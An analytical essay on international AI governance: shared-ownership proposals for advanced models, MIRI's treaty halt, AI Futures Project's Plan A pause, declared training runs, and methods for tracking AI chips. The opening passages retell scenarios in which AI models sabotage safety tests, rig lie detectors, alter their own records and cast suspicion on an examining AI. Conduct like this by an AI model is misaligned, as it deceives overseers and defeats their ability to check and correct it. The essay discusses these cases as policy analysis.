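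In the hopeful ending, American diplomats warn that the Chinese AI is probably pursuing goals of its own and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. China suspects a trick, so the Americans supply tests for China to run in its own data centres. The model passes, but it may have sabotaged the tests. Lie detectors for the human negotiators would not help either. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that China would distrust any detector built by American AI, and that Chinese AI could rig a Chinese one to make honest Americans look like liars.

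*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel from Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, describes a harder transition. Manufacturing enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, the treaty's signatories shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. Intelligence agencies hope undeclared computing power stays below 5 per cent of the total. Even at that level, the hidden chips could have half as much computing power as all the chips still running legally, and their owners would not have cut the cables.

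In the same story, the US government has two rival AIs examine each other, but this doesn't get around the limits of human inspectors. One AI is trustworthy and correctly concludes that the other is dangerous. But the dangerous one has already altered its own records, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in its examiner's behaviour. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

Stories cannot show how likely any of this is. Kokotajlo finds the sequel's rapid upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the group's simulation exercises. The stories do make clear that a government accepting Consensus-1 would need less faith in its rival, because both countries would have committed their own machines to the treaty, but far more faith in the AI that had negotiated on its behalf. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that models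 are becoming harder to monitor suggests that this would be a bad exchange at present.

### Four ways to own a model together

Joint development would leave people in charge, with several governments building and running the most capable model together so that none faced a rival doing so alone. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller includes technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could persuade a rival not to attack an AI project.

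Proposals differ widely in what would be shared. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would give one international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would have the United States and eight partners found a shareholder-owned project modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite network. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave development to companies but encourage investors around the world to buy into them. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would put most frontier computing power under an international organisation and give member states ways to switch it off.

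The table compares the four. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Proposal | Who owns the model | Who votes | Where the weights are | What stops a member leaving with the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | An international consortium | No rule proposed | One isolated site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore | A ban on large training runs elsewhere, chip export controls, secrecy and non-compete contracts |
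| Intelsat for AGI | Shareholders, with 52 per cent for the United States | Member countries, in proportion to their shares | In encrypted parts, divided among the founders | The other founders' parts, kill switches and the loss of AI trade |
| Open global investment | Shareholders of one or more companies | Shareholders, within rules set by governments | With the company | Shareholders can sell but have no copy to take; the host government could seize everything |
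| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | An international organisation | Member states, with higher thresholds for harsher penalties | A few monitored sites far from cities | Remote off-switches, loss of computing power and, as a last resort, attack |

### Votes, vetoes and off-switches

MAGIC has no voting rule because Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. The popular comparison with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does not supply a suitable one. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* presents MAGIC as a CERN-like body that would take AGI out of private hands. CERN gives each member state one vote, which is easy to accept when no member's survival depends on an experiment. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects to the comparison for a different reason, which is that people would use AGI mainly for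 commerce, whereas CERN exists for science.

Forethought gives specific terms for the Intelsat version, although it expects many of the details to be wrong. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the model or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

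With all eight partners behind it, the United States would have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough. Everyone else together would have 48 per cent and could pass nothing without the United States. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and the treaty did not fix the American share of votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, more than two-thirds on its own. The allies' real protection is therefore the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which would let any four block a major decision.

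An ally would still have to trust the United States with every decision that did not count as major. Forethought accepts this as a condition of American participation, arguing that the likely alternative is a project that the United States controls completely. The argument is reasonable as it applies to the allies.

Off-switches are a cruder form of vote. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Suppose there were nine countries, each able to act alone and each with a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or out of spite. The chance of a shutdown in any given year would be about 17 per cent. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would require roughly 30 per cent of members to act together, or three of the nine. If their errors were independent, the chance of three members making one in the same year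 would be less than 0.1 per cent. But allies would act as a bloc in a real crisis, so their errors would not be independent.

If members of this organisation disagree about a training run, a large enough minority can stop it, whereas two overseers who disagree about Taiwan cannot authorise force even if it is needed. Wrongly stopping an experiment is usually safer than wrongly letting it continue. But any bloc with 30 per cent of the membership could also threaten to cut off AI services that other members' economies had come to depend on, so each state has to trust that its rivals will never assemble such a bloc for some unrelated purpose.

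The organisation's executive would at first have the kind of independence that the European Coal and Steel Community gave its High Authority. France proposed the community in May 1950, six governments signed its treaty eleven months later, and it was operating by the summer of 1952. That is quick for a treaty, but the founders were not trying to stop an arms race among themselves, because the war was over and Germany was defeated.

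### Walking out with the weights

A member of a joint AI laboratory could prepare a breakout, a move to abandon restraint and gain a decisive lead, by copying a model that its partners had helped to pay for. Models are much easier to take than the shared equipment at a physics laboratory like CERN, whose largest accelerator is housed in a 27-kilometre tunnel. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the weights of one of their imagined superhuman systems at about ten terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives.

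Intelsat had less to fear from this. A contributor to an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that the organisation shared all its technical information, and suggests that an AI version could share much less. Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build something with commercial and strategic value, which seems right. But Intelsat's history is less encouraging about whether a joint project can keep a monopoly. Its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, and by the end of the decade it was competing with domestic satellite systems. Regional systems followed in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and in 2001 it became a private company. This competition was healthy for satellites, but an AI treaty would have failed if its members set up rival projects within ten years.

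Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders is the most promising safeguard. Six of the nine would have to contribute their parts to unlock the model, so a thief who stole one country's part could not use it. But this protects a stored model much better than a running one. To run a model, a data centre ordinarily has to decrypt its weights and load them into the chips, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. A government that sent soldiers into one might capture a working copy. Forethought includes the kill switches partly for this reason, but the allies would have to trust that the switches worked and that the Americans had not secretly disconnected them.

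Researchers who leave also take their knowledge with them. MAGIC would bind its scientists with secrecy agreements, backed by the threat of prison, and with contracts that barred them from similar projects after they left. The contracts would deter an ambitious employee but do little to stop a government that had decided to withdraw from using its scientists' knowledge, because it would be unlikely to prosecute them for coming home to help. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that broad membership conflicts with security, and propose letting many countries join the ban while few take part in the most sensitive research. The other countries would then have to trust the inner group's account of its own work.

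A member that left with knowledge but no weights could still train a new model. MAGIC would forbid this by banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere else, a limit proposed in 2023. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips running at full speed could reach that limit in less than three hours. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time, because better algorithms would get more out of each operation. Governments joining today would have to either outlaw much of the training their companies already do or accept a higher limit, which would let a member that withdrew build a dangerous model sooner.

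If models above the limit are too dangerous for companies to build, an international laboratory with a monopoly on them may not be able to control them either. Under the MAGIC proposal, the laboratory would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and stop if it could not. Members would have to trust its directors to stop even when a breakthrough seemed close and a government was threatening to leave.

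Bostrom's plan mostly avoids the problem of departing members, because an unhappy shareholder sells its shares and takes no technology with it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that this would be more practical than copying the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close, because the companies already exist. The danger is that the government of the country where the company is based could seize the model in an emergency, leaving foreign investors with a legal claim for money. The plan calls for measures to make seizure less likely, but a state that expected its security to depend on AGI would still need great confidence in another country's courts.

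### China's place in the project

Most of these proposals would reassure America's allies more than they would reassure China. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse to include it. The plan also leaves out Taiwan, to make it easier for China to join later. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would still receive a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

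To Beijing, that promise would look like a clear example of the commitment problem. China would have to stop its own work while a coalition of America and its allies pulled further ahead, and then rely on that coalition's restraint once it had superintelligence. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than its members would otherwise attempt, to build a lead that would let them slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought recognises that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

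MAGIC would be fairer in this respect, since Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing it together. But a laboratory that admits both rivals has to guard its secrets from its own staff. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy expresses the hope that European countries will start a coalition open to everyone and then press both powers to join. If both joined, each would have access to an off-switch, which is a stronger guarantee than a promise. To rely on the switch, though, each would need to know that the organisation's sites held most of the world's advanced chips.

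Some researchers propose spreading the technology instead of pooling it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, require more openness from AI laboratories and distribute power among more companies and countries. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Perry World House, suggest a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would share standards but not a model. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware, and firms would join to avoid losing access to lucrative markets. Having no common model removes the risk of anyone taking it for themselves, but every capable state then keeps its own model and has to find out what the others are training.

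## What states would promise: halts, timed pauses and declared training runs

Governments have to agree on what they are promising before they can check whether a rival is cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants them to stop building more capable AI until researchers know how to make it safe. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), usually called Plan A, would let AI improve for several more years under a shared ceiling and then pause it just short of superintelligence. A much weaker agreement would only require each country to announce its largest training runs in advance. A stricter promise removes more of the danger, but a country gains more by breaking it and inspectors have more to check.

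| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Warning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states give up | Large training runs, and research that makes AI more capable | AI above a ceiling that rises until about 2035 and then stays put until about 2040 | The option of starting a large run in secret |
| What they may still do | Run existing models and train small ones | Train, sell and use AI up to the ceiling | Anything they announce |
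| What a rival has to check | Where the chips are, what they are doing and what researchers are working on | Where the chips are, what they are doing and how capable new models are | That nobody has started a large run without announcing it |

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's proposed halt as a draft treaty with commentary. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping, and that AI developers are not on course to solve alignment in time.

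MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The MAGIC proposal has the same limit but lets an international laboratory exceed it. MIRI's draft has no such exception. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then check at the data centre that the run used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

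A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them, which no treaty could take back. People could keep using today's chatbots. Regulators could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, in some cases above the main limit.

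The ban would start slightly below the amount of compute some leading developers were already using. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted limits below their existing levels before, when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations, which a developer can calculate in advance.

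An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body would do the daily work, but either member could veto its decisions, and the council could act only by consensus. This suits two rivals because neither could outvote the other. But if the United States found signs of a hidden data centre in China and asked for a short-notice inspection, China's representative would have to agree to it. The United States could still rely on its spies, whose work the draft explicitly protects. But it could not be sure what a refusal meant, and it has misread obstruction before, in Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

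The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after years of successful alignment research, and once governments have ways to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. They think it might last for decades.

They want to stop early because a late halt would have to cover much more. Barnett (2026), also at MIRI, explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If somebody trained a model that could do AI research by itself, governments would have to watch every small cluster that might be running it. Deleting the model would not end the need for monitoring, because nobody could prove to a rival that no copies remained.

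The draft lets people run existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to help much with building superintelligence. AI agents have since taken over much of the programming at AI companies, so a halt signed now would probably have to restrict some inference too.

### Countries that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to cover nearly everyone. Members could buy AI chips if they let inspectors monitor them. Outsiders normally could not buy chips or chipmaking machines, and members might also stop renting them computing power. Members would then turn to sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

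Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the rules and admit inspectors without signing the agreement, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They expect most other countries to follow once the two great powers agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises Plan A for a similar assumption. He argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and industrial profits instead of simply joining. That seems right, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government could demand a lot in return for its cooperation.

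A member could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or let inspectors supervise their destruction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. A government leaving because it felt threatened would be unlikely to give up this hardware first, so the clause would mainly signal to everyone when the remaining members might attack.

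### Six stages and a list of costs

Scher and colleagues see no political will for the treaty yet, but offer a hypothetical route to it in six stages. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Next, the two governments would set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems every year and announce major training runs in advance. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. The fifth stage would be for solving alignment and the other problems, and the sixth for building superintelligence carefully.

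Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would have serious drawbacks. It would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Central control of chips and records of what researchers do could help an authoritarian government, although they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. The United States would also lose its technological lead. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a state that openly broke the agreement might need little time to build something dangerous. Destroying the chips and the factories could stretch that time to a decade or more, but would also end the services that the chips provide.

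Moving in stages resembles how past arms control developed, but it is slow. Meanwhile, more chips reach more places, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP offers less protection each year.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If the factor is *g*, the compute falls a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log *g* years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would therefore take 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years at the slow rate, or 1.1 years at the fast one.

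MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how quickly that safety margin could disappear.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years for what takes 10²⁴ today | Time on 16 unmonitored chips |
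|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 10-fold | 10²² | 7 days |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

Legal training runs would also become more powerful. After about six years at the slow rate, or 20 months at the fast one, a developer could match what a hundred-day run on 100,000 fast chips achieves today without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. At the slow rate, an allowance of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Under their voting rules, the head of the technical body could lower a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. A government whose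 scientists had secretly found a more efficient method would have good reason to refuse approval.

Efficiency might improve more slowly under a halt, because researchers test many new methods by training large models. One participant in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a training ban eliminated that share, the hundredfold fall would take ten times as long, or 42 years at the slow rate and 11 at the fast one. That would make a halt much easier to sustain, but the 90 per cent is one person's estimate, and a single discovery could shorten those times. Scher and colleagues cite a calculation that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

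### Restricting research

A lasting limit on training therefore needs a limit on research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but think they are unavoidable. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

MIRI's draft covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, more advanced chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. An international office would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain free as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. It could be hard to tell in advance which research meets that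 condition. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 in work on machine translation, which would have looked like a particular use.

Breaches would also be hard to detect. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but developing a new idea may take only a few people and ordinary computers. The draft therefore proposes monitoring people. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in the organisations most likely to commit breaches. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

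Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Other governments might well notice if many of those few hundred suddenly stopped publishing and moved to a military town. But some 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and millions know the basics, so a patient government could recruit talented graduates whom no other government was tracking.

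The draft allows a researcher's home government to supervise the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials, but someone who works on a secret state programme is unlikely to admit it in front of that state's representative. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments unwilling to open military data centres may be just as unwilling to open classified laboratories, even if nothing forbidden is inside. If AI systems can do the research themselves, tracking human researchers will achieve much less.

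Inspectors would read the code of every approved run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done banned research. This indirect check might expose a careless company, but it would miss a state that used its discoveries only on a hidden cluster.

Governments have controlled dangerous knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying AI researchers to do something else might likewise work better than threatening them, but a government could still employ them itself.

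Secrecy could even make a treaty between great powers less stable. One participant in the discussion of Plan A wanted to confine advanced AI knowledge to vetted researchers, with China and the United States placing officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that if such a laboratory discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and either could secretly use it. Vetting would keep the discovery from terrorists and small states, but not from the two governments the treaty most needed to restrain. An outright ban on the research avoids this problem only if nobody makes the discovery.

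### Plan A's later pause

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They make AI research public and bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the rest of the bargain in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies keep training and selling better models, up to a capability ceiling that the two countries raise at the same time and rate. Around 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, the countries stop raising the ceiling. Vast numbers of expert-level systems then work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres, while people and other AI systems monitor them. Development restarts in 2040 if the work succeeds. If it doesn't, the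 pause can continue indefinitely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), a summary of their interview with Kokotajlo.

China has a reason to sign because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. America's reasons are weaker. In the story, alarming events convince Washington that it has no control over the race and can't slow down without China. Alexander acknowledges that the plot assumes America acts wisely and that only the other countries' behavior is meant to be believable. Still, Plan A would be easier to sell to American companies than MIRI's halt. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor in July, and under the plan companies could keep releasing better products for years.

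The main reason for pausing late is that expert-level systems could do far more alignment research than people alone. Alexander thinks today's imperfect safety methods might still more or less work on them, but the plan relies mainly on guarding and monitoring the data centres, not on those methods. He expects these security measures to contain expert-level AI but not a superintelligence. Time is also short, because treaties collapse, hidden chips keep running and better algorithms eventually put dangerous training within reach of small laboratories. Alexander also argues, though the scenario does not, that the longer the world waits for advanced AI, the longer it lives with other dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

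The choice between an early halt and a later pause depends partly on how long the agreement is likely to last. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Human researchers need 30 years to solve alignment by themselves, or ten years with expert-level AI, but using the AI carries a 20 per cent chance of losing control of it. The early halt then has a 21 per cent chance (0.95³⁰) of lasting long enough, while the later pause has a 48 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰ × 0.8) of succeeding. If the yearly chance of collapse is only 1 per cent, the early halt is slightly better, at 74 per cent against 72 per cent.

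The example treats every collapse as equally bad, which makes Plan A look better than it should. If MIRI's halt failed, states would go back to racing with roughly the models they had when the halt began. If Plan A failed in 2036, they would resume with enormous numbers of expert-level AI researchers and many more chips, and might reach superintelligence very quickly. To address this risk, the scenario includes a scheme for destroying both sides' chips if the deal breaks down.

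Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI would help much with alignment. Systems weak enough to be safe might not be able to solve it, and any that could might already be dangerous. They call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Their disagreement with Plan A is narrower than this suggests, because one of Plan A's authors wrote in the online discussion that a long halt, which the scenario includes as Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

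Plan A tries to keep limits from weakening by having regulators slow the search for better algorithms, so that most progress comes from adding chips. A secret project can copy an algorithm easily, but it has to obtain chips physically. Another participant proposed the reverse, restricting the supply of chips severely and letting algorithms improve, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. That version would not require anyone to police ideas, but its limits would weaken for the reasons that worry Barnett.

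A ceiling on capability is also harder to apply than a count of operations. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills after its release. The method could be very valuable, but regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and this model would keep changing afterwards. A frantic international debate follows, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan proposes no procedure for settling such disputes. MIRI's rule is crude but clear. A large run may not use the technique until it is on the approved list, and either government can keep it off. Under Plan A, the two governments would have to judge each case afresh, knowing whose companies stood to gain.

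### Declaring a run without limiting it

Two countries could also adopt the advance notice in the second of MIRI's stages as a warning-only agreement. Each would tell the other before starting a training run above an agreed size, and would then be free to proceed as it liked. MIRI's version adds yearly confidential reports on each important system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not its weights or algorithms. A rival could still use the locations to choose targets for an attack, so a government might agree to give warnings but refuse to disclose where its data centres are.

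Warnings can encourage states to hold back even when none has promised to. In the earlier example with two rival states, restraint became the better choice once the chance of discovering a secret race in time exceeded one in three. Reliable declarations would raise that chance, so a state that had received no declaration from its rival could reasonably wait.

Notice of a training run has to be long enough for a rival to act on. If a country announces a 100-day run 30 days ahead, its rival has 130 days to respond before the model is finished. That is enough time to open negotiations or start a similar run on existing chips, but not to build a new data centre.

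The country that is behind usually has more to gain from warnings. Suppose the United States leads. Declaring a run hurts it only if China would not otherwise have found out in time. Let *u* be the chance of that and *D* the damage from China's earlier response. In return, the United States has a chance *r* of learning about a Chinese run that it would have missed, which is worth *B*. Openness also reduces by *s* the chance that China, out of fear, launches an attack that would do the United States harm *W*. The United States should agree to exchange declarations if *rB* + *sW* > *uD*.

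With *u* = 0.2 and *D* = 10, the United States loses 2 by accepting. If *r* = 0.05, *B* = 20, *s* = 0.01 and *W* = 200, it gains 1 + 2 = 3, so it accepts. If it is certain of its lead and does not fear attack, *r* and *s* are both zero, so it gains nothing and refuses. It also refuses if it can hide its runs well enough to raise *u* to 0.6, because the loss would then be 6, more than the gain of 3.

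A leader is therefore most likely to agree to declare its training runs when it would struggle to keep them secret and isn't sure how far ahead it is. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and companies or journalists have already reported many of them publicly. But a rival can't learn from seeing a building when a run inside will start or how big it will be, so a declaration would still reveal something new.

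Announcing a run could also speed up the race, since a state that was holding back only because its rival seemed to be doing the same would now have a reason to start. A government could also hide an important run among dozens of routine announcements. As methods improve, the size of a run becomes a less reliable guide to what the resulting model can do, so the threshold for declarations would have to fall over time, like the threshold for a ban. States might accept a lower threshold more readily for declarations than for a ban, because it would add paperwork without closing laboratories.

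The 1922 naval treaty also required its members to list their large warships and tell each other when they replaced one. False reports would have achieved little, because battleships were hard to hide. An undeclared training run is much harder to detect, so a country's silence reassures its rival only if the rival knows roughly how many chips the country has and where they are.

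## Finding and counting the chips

A government can count its rival's AI chips by tracking new ones from the factory and by searching for those already installed. Tracking new chips looks practical today because very few factories make them. Searching works well for large data centres but badly for small ones, so the hardest chips to count are those that disappeared before anyone started keeping records.

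Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work.) They work from the principle that somebody must supervise any collection of chips large enough to break the rules. They found that the proposals concentrate on chips inspectors already know about, and pay less attention to preventing new chips from being diverted or to finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

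### From the factory to a registered site

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. Inspectors at a chip factory could estimate its output from the number of silicon wafers it uses, the number of chips that fit on each wafer and the share of chips that work.

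The share of chips that work is probably the easiest figure for a factory to falsify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory uses 10,000 wafers a month and fits 60 chips on each, and that half of them work, giving 300,000 good chips. If it reports that only 45 per cent work, 30,000 good chips a month go unreported. Memory sales provide a cross-check. If each chip needs six stacks of memory, the unreported chips need 180,000 stacks, which some memory maker must have sold.

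Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking every new chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation would be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production. But they do not examine commercial and legal obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A*, both countries would take part in auditing the factories.

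Sales records then show who bought the chips. Using public information, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

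Knowing who owns a chip is much easier than knowing where it is. The buildings Epoch AI has identified house only about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems but only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Customs records can show a chip crossing a border if the exporter described the cargo honestly.

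Governments could fill many of these gaps by requiring owners to declare their chips. In Plan A's scenario, as described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) declare first. Within a year, investigators account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Chip factories and other suppliers also declare their sales, so a buyer who leaves 5,000 chips off its list could be caught unless the seller omits them too.

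The owners then move their chips into licensed data centres that both countries can audit. Alexander calls these "whitesites". Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Keeping the chips together makes the registry much easier to check, and an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place if something goes wrong.

### What satellites and electricity records can find

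Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without permission from the country below. The best clue is cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of how this clue becomes less useful as a site gets smaller.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Constant power use | Cooling equipment | What an observer sees |
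|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Equipment that looks far too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Something like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container with nothing unusual outside |

Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The study also tested ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a government deliberately hid it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

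Electricity records can support the satellite evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to investigate one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a hidden cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts resembles millions of ordinary American businesses. The verifier would also need help from the local electricity company, and a secret site could generate its own power.

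Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a rival can close its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could help expose an underground site, but someone has to put them nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

### Checking that registered chips stay put

A chip's owner could still move it after it enters the registry. A chip with a secret digital key can prove roughly where it is by signing a reply to a message from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. No inspector has to visit, and the check reveals only a general location. But anyone who extracts the key can answer for the chip from somewhere else, and older chips lack the built-in security that the check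 needs.

Physical counts are simpler and need no new technology. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips at a site but has replaced 200 of them with dummies. An inspector who tests 150 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. This works only if the inspector chooses which chips to test and the owner cannot put real chips back the night before the inspection.

Even a careful count can only confirm the chips a country has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Heim and colleagues, 2025) therefore also considers how states could verify that a country has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

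### Where Plan A's 98.5 per cent comes from

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators should be able to trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Hamamoto points out that the plan's main text uses different numbers. In the scenario, investigators cannot trace about 1 per cent of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images reveal half of this missing compute. To find the remaining 0.5 per cent, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare.

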